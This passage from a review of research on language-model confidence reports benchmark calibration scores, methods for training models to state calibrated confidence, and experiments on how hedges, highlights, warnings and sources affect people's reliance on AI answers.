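| Training | A few tokens, after expensive training | Control of the model and checkable questions | Clusters on a few values and weakens on unfamiliar questions |

### Stated confidence in leading models

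ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests the confidence that models report when asked. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which its creators keep private so that developers can't train on them. A quarter concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The rest require multi-step calculations, exact words from well-known books, or facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, although three of them are GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning.

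Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Two models shared the best score, 0.103, and five did worse than the guesser. The table shows those seven models and the one human tester. Its last column gives the score each would have had by always reporting their overall accuracy as their confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
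|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A system can score worse than guessing and still give far more useful answers. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.21, which is worse than the guesser's score. The last column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better than that baseline, so their confidence figures carried some information about individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures carried almost none, and a constant figure would have served users better than the ones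 from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied at the top, but Gemini owed more of its score to correct answers, while Claude gained more from its confidence figures. The human tester gained the most from confidence figures, scoring about half what they would have scored by giving the same confidence for every answer (lower is better).

That tester was one volunteer with internet access and a minute for each question. The gap between 0.103 and 0.105 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, so it doesn't show that either model judges its own answers better than this person did, let alone better than people in general.

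ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Across the models, most refusals came on questions about the wording of books, usually because of copyright, so some scores partly reflect a model's copyright policy. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of cases.

Newer versions did better in some product lines. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6 (lower is better). But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score of all. A team that switches models can't assume that its old confidence threshold still works.

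### Confidence moves less than difficulty

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running their study, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The 11 models they tested had an average stated confidence of 88% but got 79% of answers right.

The nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. On logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, GPT-4o reported 86% confidence and got 36% right. On science trivia, OpenAI's o3 reported 83% confidence and got 98% right. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would make o3's trivia figures less accurate and barely improve GPT-4o's on the puzzles.

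One of the question sets resembles checking a draft against its source. Each model received a short passage, a question and an answer, and was falsely told that it had written the answer. About 52% of the answers were correct. o3's average confidence in them was 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%. A product that asks a model to check its own draft could therefore get a useful signal from one model, while another approves almost everything.

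The life-expectancy task described earlier isolates the effect of difficulty, because only the person's age and sex and the permitted margin change between questions. The models' confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than their true chance of success did. When the guess had to fall within one year of the actual age at death, the models reported 34.2% confidence and their true chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% confidence and the true chance was 92.0%.

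Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, came much closer than ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Actual success rate | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, was an extreme case. Its stated confidence averaged 80% and hardly fell as the questions became harder.

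Some reasoning models may have memorised the American life tables that supply the true probabilities. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in about 70% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found almost none for the two Claude reasoning models, which still had lower calibration error than every chat model, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap between reasoning and chat models. Differences in size, age and training might explain it, because the study compared separate models rather than switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

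The study provides little evidence about models that decline to answer, because Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and any question to which at least one model gave no usable answer. These exclusions cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

### What training for calibration changes

Rewarding honest confidence can greatly improve calibration. Guo and colleagues reduced calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

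Training on correctness alone has less predictable effects. Finlay and colleagues found that it raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 83%, but also its calibration error from 0.137 to 0.162. The model's AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, meaning its confidence was little better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with Qwen3-8B. Correctness training cut the model's calibration error in maths from 0.472 to 0.199. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 71%, which could help explain the drop, because a model that nearly always claims to be sure becomes less overconfident just by being right more often. But higher accuracy doesn't explain why its AUROC also improved. The effect of correctness training seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

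Even after explicit calibration training, models tend to keep giving the same few confidence values. Wang and colleagues examined three small open models before such training and found that fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%. Wrong answers also clustered at high confidence values.

The training method helps to preserve this habit, because it can reward only the figures that a model actually produces. For a confidence value i, the push towards using it more often is

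π_i × (u_i − J)

where π_i is the probability that the model reports that value, u_i is the expected reward for doing so, and J is the average reward over all values. If the model reports 30% once in a thousand answers, the push towards 30% is only a thousandth of the difference in reward. After training, the model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

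When a model's confidence values cluster, designers have fewer thresholds to choose from. Fan and colleagues found that one model had only ten usable thresholds after calibration training on programming tasks. Half of all its answers had the highest confidence value, so a team that wanted to accept only the safest third couldn't have identified them.

They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the relative probability of the two instead of having the model write its confidence as a number. This gave 932 usable thresholds on the programming tasks. Among the 80% of maths answers in which the model was most confident, 96.2% were right, compared with 94.1% for the best model that wrote a number, although the new model also answered more questions correctly overall.

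Some of the missing detail was already in the older models. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the probabilities of all the digits a model might have written, instead of using only the one it wrote, the correctness-trained model's AUROC in maths rose from 0.775 to 0.864. The method did little for calibration, but it needs no further training, so a developer with access to token probabilities could easily try it.

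Wang and colleagues instead teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values before the reward stage begins. They collect 50 answers to each question and score each answer 100% if right and 0% if wrong. An answer's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 30 were right, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value. With one common reward method, this preparation lowered the final calibration error in maths from 0.145 to 0.086. On general questions, which the training had not covered, the error fell from 0.312 to 0.182, about twice the error in maths.

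Finlay and colleagues' method, which trains a model to report confidence both before and after reasoning, also worked less well on unfamiliar questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028 on maths but 0.296 on obscure factual questions, of which it got only 5% right. The 0.296 was still the lowest error on those questions among the seven methods they compared. The maths figure is somewhat flattering, because they used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

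A model can also signal doubt before it finishes. Guo and colleagues trained one to insert a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points, or 3.5 with the marker. A wrong answer lost 2 points, or none with the marker. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Ignoring a further penalty for repeated markers, the model does better to use the marker when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

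They combined the marker with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and used both to decide when to search for documents. The system flagged 128 of 848 wrong answers before training and 576 of 653 after. Accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form rose from 59% to almost 100%.

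### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning makes token probabilities less informative. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied open models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in its answer rose as it reasoned, ending higher than when it answered straight away. The reasoning usually makes clear what the answer will be before the model writes it, so the final tokens are easy to predict even if the reasoning is wrong.

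In these tests, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The length of the reasoning did not cause this, since longer reasoning came with lower confidence on average. Agreement among ten answers still predicted correctness well, and often better than it did without reasoning, probably because each answer comes from a fresh line of reasoning. Welch and colleagues got mixed results when they asked the models to judge their own answers.

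ConfidenceBench ran GPT-5 at three reasoning settings, which makes it a cleaner test of stated confidence than the life-expectancy task. The Brier score was 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest. Moving from low to standard seems to have improved the score. The difference between standard and highest is within the variation between runs, so the longest reasoning brought no visible further benefit.

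Models can also fail to use what they know while they are reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check formal proofs. The models often made logical errors that they rejected when shown the same step on its own. This gives designers a reason to check each claim separately from the text that led up to it, though it is an open question whether this works as well for clinical notes as for formal logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found widespread overconfidence when models filled gaps in proofs, and warn against relying on a simple confidence threshold.

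Models don't always decline to answer when their confidence is low. In ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 models almost never declined, and expressed doubt by giving lower confidence percentages. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures whether models decline questions that have no answer. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, its results showed that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining and lead to confident hallucinations. If a product must withhold low-confidence answers, its own software should apply the confidence threshold.

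Developers have since released successors to the leading models in all these comparisons, so the rankings are out of date. A buyer can look for newer figures in independent tests or in a model's system card, the developer's report on its capabilities and risks. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the share of questions that the model declined to answer. On the factual test described earlier, o4-mini made far more errors than GPT-5-mini because it seldom declined. The buyer also needs to know whether the model could search for documents during the test and how any confidence figure was obtained.

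### Open-ended text in a particular workplace

Nearly all of these tests use questions with one right answer that software can check, but a clinical note may contain 40 separate statements. If each statement is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole note has only about a 45% chance of being right. A product could report that figure with perfect calibration and still not show the clinician which statement to check.

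Scoring each line of a note separately can also produce mostly false alarms, because errors are much rarer among the lines of a note than among answers to benchmark questions. The models in ConfidenceBench got between 17% and 45% of answers wrong. Suppose that 20 lines in 1,000 are wrong, and that a signal flags 80% of the wrong lines and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 16 wrong lines and 49 right ones, so about three flags in four would be false alarms. On a benchmark where a third of the answers were wrong, the same signal would give one false alarm in every nine flags.

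Omissions are even harder to detect, since a missing allergy leaves no sentence to score. Comparing several drafts would help if some of them mentioned the allergy, but not if they all left it out. Comparison can also miss invented text, because a model that habitually writes an examination section may invent one in every draft.

Benchmarks also come with an answer key, whereas two clinicians can disagree about whether a detail in a note is a fair inference or a fabrication. To find out whether an AI scribe's confidence figures are reliable, a hospital has to settle such disagreements and then compare drafts with recordings. At two errors per hundred lines, its reviewers would need to check about 1,000 lines to find 20 errors, and start again whenever the provider changed the model.

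## Experiments on displayed confidence and warnings

Researchers study how people respond to confidence cues and warnings by asking volunteers to answer questions with the help of an AI system that is sometimes wrong. One group sees only the system's answers. Other groups see the same answers with a percentage, a highlight, a hedging phrase or a warning.

### How the experiments measure reliance

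The questions have definite answers that most volunteers don't know, and many are yes-or-no questions about medicine. Researchers prepare the AI's answers in advance, so everyone gets the same right and wrong advice. Volunteers can often look things up before giving a final answer. The researchers then measure agreement (how often the final answer matches the AI's), accuracy, checking (whether the person opened a link or ran a search) and self-confidence. Many researchers also ask volunteers how much they trust the system.

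Lower agreement can mean that people are catching errors, that they are rejecting good advice, or both. Researchers therefore have to count the two kinds of case separately. Let π be the share of the AI's answers that are right, a_R the share of right answers that people accept, and a_W the share of wrong answers that they accept. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so

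accuracy = π × a_R + (1 − π) × (1 − a_W)

Suppose people accept 95% of an AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these rates to 85% and 50%. If the AI is right half the time, the warning raises the accuracy of people's decisions from 62.5% to 67.5%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the warning lowers their accuracy from 82% to 78%, because in every hundred answers they catch four more errors but reject eight more right answers. In the second case, people make worse decisions even though the warning has reduced both trust and overreliance.

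Several of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong half the time, because researchers need plenty of errors to study. This choice favours any cue that makes people more cautious. It also simplifies the formula to

accuracy = ½ + (a_R − a_W) / 2

so only the gap between the two acceptance rates matters. A cue that raises or lowers both rates equally leaves accuracy where it was.

### Numeric confidence before chatbots

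The first experiments used systems that made a single prediction, such as whether a piece of text was positive or negative. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy displayed a confidence score with each recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain that people also struggled with the system's low-confidence cases, so they knew when to doubt it but had no better answer of their own.

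In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that displaying a system's numeric confidence improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions, as Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. Adding explanations did not improve performance further. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a stated confidence score changed people's beliefs about whether an answer was right, but that the accuracy people had seen had more influence on which answers they accepted.

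These studies showed that people respond to a numerical confidence score. They are less informative about chatbots, whose answers may contain a dozen claims of varying reliability and can express doubt in ordinary words. Later experiments therefore compared ways of phrasing doubt, attached scores to parts of an answer, and varied how closely the confidence cue matched the answer's actual accuracy.

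### Hedging phrases

Kim and colleagues tested hedging phrases with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw the plain answers. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but". A fourth group answered without AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

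| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Used their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

(The last group's agreement figure is how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.)

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

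The people without AI did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, and they spent less time on each question than the group with plain answers (1.57 minutes versus 2.13). The AI got only half of its yes-or-no questions right, no better than a coin toss, so volunteers lost little by distrusting it. In this experiment, hedging mostly undid the harm the AI had caused. Hedging could have quite a different effect on users of a more accurate system.

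The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no indication of which answers were wrong, and the gain probably came from greater wariness of the system as a whole. Within the first-person group, people said they used their own search more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (34.1% against 23.0%), but their accuracy was almost the same (75.7% against 73.6%). Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim's hedges as having no effect on accuracy, which is true when comparing hedged with unhedged answers but not when comparing groups.

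The first-person wording also made people less keen to use the system. Their average score was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. A company that judges a product by repeat use would have a reason to choose the impersonal wording, although it did less for accuracy.

Hedging some answers may also make the others seem more reliable. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones. The group that never saw a hedge agreed with 80.9% of answers. The difference between 84.7% and 80.9% could be due to chance, but one participant said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

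People are sensitive to small changes in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used trivia questions to measure how often people would rely on an answer that came with each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The difference between "pretty sure" and "sure" is harder to attribute to chance. If a model switched from one to the other with no change in its accuracy, people's reliance on it could change greatly.

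In its design guidance, Microsoft gives examples of first-person hedges, including numeric ones such as "I am 60% confident that". It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the product's actual users.

### What readers infer from the text

Most chatbot answers come with no confidence cue, and readers judge reliability from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those judgements with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities that volunteers did not see. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Volunteers read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

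The comparison yields two measures. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' estimates match the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' estimates separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps appeared when readers saw the models' ordinary explanations. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy, and the explanations left out some of the information about likely errors that the token probabilities contained.

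In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths and with low, medium or high confidence in the opening words. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

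Steyvers and colleagues tested this method under favourable conditions. They chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A product whose confidence values cluster near the top of the scale, like those of several models in the previous section, would have less variation to put into words. The models they tested are also old, and the volunteers mainly estimated probabilities, a task that is easier to score than a decision but further from ordinary use.

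The result about length matters for AI scribes, because a long, detailed note may look more reliable than a short one. Designers comparing two versions of a cue also need to keep the text the same length, or they could mistake the effect of length for the effect of the cue.

### Word highlights, step scores and single percentages

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether scores for parts of an answer work better than a single percentage. The 192 American participants saw eight medical questions, modelled on those of Kim and colleagues, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine.

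All four groups of 48 read the same answers. The baseline group saw no confidence cue. The second group saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a red bar. The third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the points for and against it, with a percentage on each. The fourth saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them, and could hover over a word to see its exact score.

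Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The other two formats had no significant effect on agreement. Splitting the figures by whether the AI was right shows what the shading did:

| | Accepted when AI was right | Accepted when AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Step-level scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
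| Word-level shading | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

(A second set of figures in the same paper differs by up to five points but puts the formats in the same order.)

With shading, people accepted about six points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so the gap between the two hardly changed. The single percentage seems to have narrowed the gap, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65.7% with no cue, 61.7% with one percentage, 64.6% with step-level scores and 64.8% with shading, and these differences weren't significant either. With only 384 answers per group, two groups could easily differ by six points by chance. The experiment rules out a large benefit from these cues, but not a small one.

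Surprisingly, marking doubtful words increased agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people locally, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Some volunteers used the red words as a guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". The shading also reflected how likely the wording was, not whether it was true. In an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting code that a programmer would probably need to edit helped people finish tasks faster. A highlight may work better when it marks something the user has to do.

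Step-level scores instead led people to check less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI any more often, so they may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the checks they skipped had not been catching many errors. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

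Step-level scores and the single percentage both reduced people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 3.96 and 4.09 respectively. This may be an improvement, since people who saw no cue were very confident but got a third of the questions wrong.

The formats also differed in the source of their numbers, since the model generated the percentages itself, whereas the software calculated the shading. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues used typical signals without selecting them for accuracy. Better signals might have helped people more, but many products would have no better ones to display.

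### Labels and sources on a chatbot screen

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler cues in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave five times the correct starting dose.

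A control group saw the answer alone. The others saw one of five designs:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence saying that sources agreed or disagreed

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, both out of 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was right, and they rated their trust again.

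Before the reveal, the choice of design accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust, after allowing for the other factors. People trusted the percentage least, 0.13 standard deviations below the plain label and 0.16 below the source icons. But most of the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed separately had preferred percentages to labels. The designs did not differ significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was.

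| | Before the reveal | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in trust due to design | 0.3% | No significant effect |
| Difference in trust between right and wrong answers | 0.08 standard deviations | 1.94 standard deviations |

The designs no longer had an effect after the reveal because a confidence cue forecasts whether the answer is right, and by then people already knew. The small effects before the reveal are better evidence about ordinary use, where people have to act before they find out. The lack of an effect afterward doesn't show that cues are useless there.

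The level of confidence mattered slightly more than the design. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers at almost exactly 3.77 and wrong answers at almost exactly 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Warren and colleagues had paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so following the label could not help anyone tell which answers were right. The label had much the same effect on ratings of right and wrong answers.

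After the reveal, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error is especially damaging and that designers should lean towards stating less confidence. Part of this difference may come from where people's trust started. If everyone's trust ends up at about the same level once they know the answer, it has to drop more for people who started higher.

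Participants saw only one screenshot, so the study could measure only first impressions. They did not have to make a decision, open a source or deal with the consequences of a mistake, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the effects small. Even so, a sample of this size would probably have revealed a strong influence on first impressions.

### Standing warnings

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. Because the notice never changes, it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, so by itself it can only make them more or less cautious in general.

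Disclaimers have reduced excessive trust in AI or overreliance on it in some tests. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Metzger and colleagues reduced people's excessive trust in a chatbot in 2024 by adding statements about its limitations. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance, although the effect varied with the task and the user.

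Zhou and colleagues tested whether more informative warnings work better than a generic disclaimer. They divided 500 people into five groups. One group saw only the disclaimer, and the other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards covered either AI in general or health in particular, and some sets also explained how the models produce errors. All the groups then went through the same five scripted health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to rely on it.

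The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the generic disclaimer, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. On average, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' registered prediction that learning about the risks would help people decide. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who said they disliked effortful thinking. The test of AI knowledge had only two questions, so the result for people who knew more about AI needs repeating with a better measure.

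People who knew less about AI began with more trust in it, and the cards reduced their trust the most. This is useful if they trusted it too much. But the scripted conversations didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether people made better choices. Making people more confident in their decisions is also a doubtful goal, because someone who has just learned that a system is unreliable may have good reason to feel less sure. People continued to prefer chatbots to web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

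Every group saw a warning, so the study doesn't show how the generic notice compares with no warning. It does show that a stronger message can change people's attitudes more than the generic notice does, at least for one session.

A regular chatbot user may see the same warning every day for a year, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether warnings become less effective with repetition. Volunteers typically spent about 20 minutes on Kim's study and 24 on that of Villavicencio and colleagues. Warren's volunteers saw a single screenshot, and Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes in one sitting.

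A notice can become useless because users stop noticing it or because they already accept its message. In the experiment on word highlights, many of the people who saw no cue still checked the AI's answers because they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. A reminder would have changed little. A product team that sees no response to its footer can't tell whether users have stopped reading it or already agree with it. A more prominent footer might help only in the first case.

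### Better judgement or a general shift in caution

Supporters of confidence cues can cite two studies. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. In a 2023 study of a music recommender, Radensky and colleagues found that accurate confidence signals increased trust without encouraging overreliance. Supporters can also argue that users who aren't told about a known risk of error are left to judge by fluency and length, which are worse guides.

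The opposing view is that cues usually make people accept more answers or fewer, whether the answers are right or wrong. Word-level shading and Warren's labels both had this effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), as summarised by Warren and colleagues, found that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the system is wrong, and a lab experiment in which half the answers are wrong makes highlighting look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

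Much of the disagreement arises because the cue tracked the errors in some experiments but not in others. Kim's and Warren's studies used cues that, by design, did not do so, and following them therefore could not make people more selective. In an experiment with 210 people, Poelitz and colleagues directly varied whether the cue tracked the errors. Volunteers read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, without being able to see what the AI then did. They judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said how they would respond.

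With only the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and told right from wrong no better than chance. In another group, the AI's message described the chosen piece precisely, and the researchers, who knew the answers, added a hedge when the placement was wrong. This group accepted 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones. The groups' messages differed in length by only a few words, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

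A fifth group saw the same descriptions, with hedges added where the model's own uncertainty was high. That signal was barely better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC of about 0.55. People still deferred to the hedges, but their decisions didn't improve, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Volunteers said what they would do rather than taking part in a live exchange, so the exact rates may not carry over to working products. The contrast between the two kinds of hedge is still the clearest evidence that people can use a cue selectively if it is accurate.

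This evidence suggests that confidence cues often fail because the signal behind them is unreliable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUROC values and argues that current models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to remove the errors without losing much of their usefulness. Even a good signal may not be enough if people can't work out the right answer themselves. The volunteers with medical questions often couldn't find it even when they looked, as in Zhang's experiment in 2020. A clinician who reads a scribe's note an hour after the consultation is better able to check it, because they remember whether they examined the patient.

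A four-group experiment could show where a particular product's confidence cues fail. The first group would see no cues, the second would see cues placed at random, the third would see the same number placed by the product's own signal, and the fourth would see cues that the researchers had placed on known errors. If the second and third groups behaved alike, the product's cues would only be changing how cautious people are. If the fourth group caught more errors and the third didn't, the signal would need improvement. If even the fourth group did no better, people would be overlooking the cues or would have no way to correct what the cues marked. A fifth group working without AI, like Kim's, would show whether the product helps at all.

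Researchers would have to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and use a realistic error rate. At two errors per hundred lines, each volunteer would have to read about 200 lines to see four errors. This makes the experiment slow and expensive, which helps explain why so many studies make half the answers wrong.

To test for warning fatigue, a team would need to plant known errors among the drafts over weeks of ordinary work and remove them before they could do harm. If users caught fewer of these errors as the weeks passed, the team could change the warning's appearance for a random half of the users. If only that half then caught more errors, this would suggest that people had stopped noticing the old warning.

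## Experiments on sources, friction and human review

A user who doubts an answer still has to check it. Designers can make checking easier by providing supporting material, or require it by adding a step that users can't skip. They can also require a reviewer to approve every output. Researchers test these measures mainly by planting errors and counting how many people accept them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

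Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer, and many add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants judged answers by the supporting details, looked for sources, and grew wary when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of its answers came either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, and asked participants not to search the web themselves.

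| | Accepted when AI was right | Accepted when AI was wrong | People's accuracy | Their accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes the acceptance rates would stay the same.)

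When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the right answers were surprising. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, a selective effect that most confidence displays failed to produce.

As with warnings, which design works better depends on the system's accuracy. Sources alone gave the best results with an AI that was right half the time. If these acceptance rates held, sources with an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

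Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and with only three questions affected, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

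### Links that few people open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but ignored them and 19.5% for people who had none. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

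Links can make an answer look better supported than it is. The pages behind Theta's links were real and mostly accurate, so they could rarely have supported a wrong answer. Yet adding them to a bare wrong answer raised the average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) also cites an earlier experiment in which citations increased trust even though they gave the claim little support.

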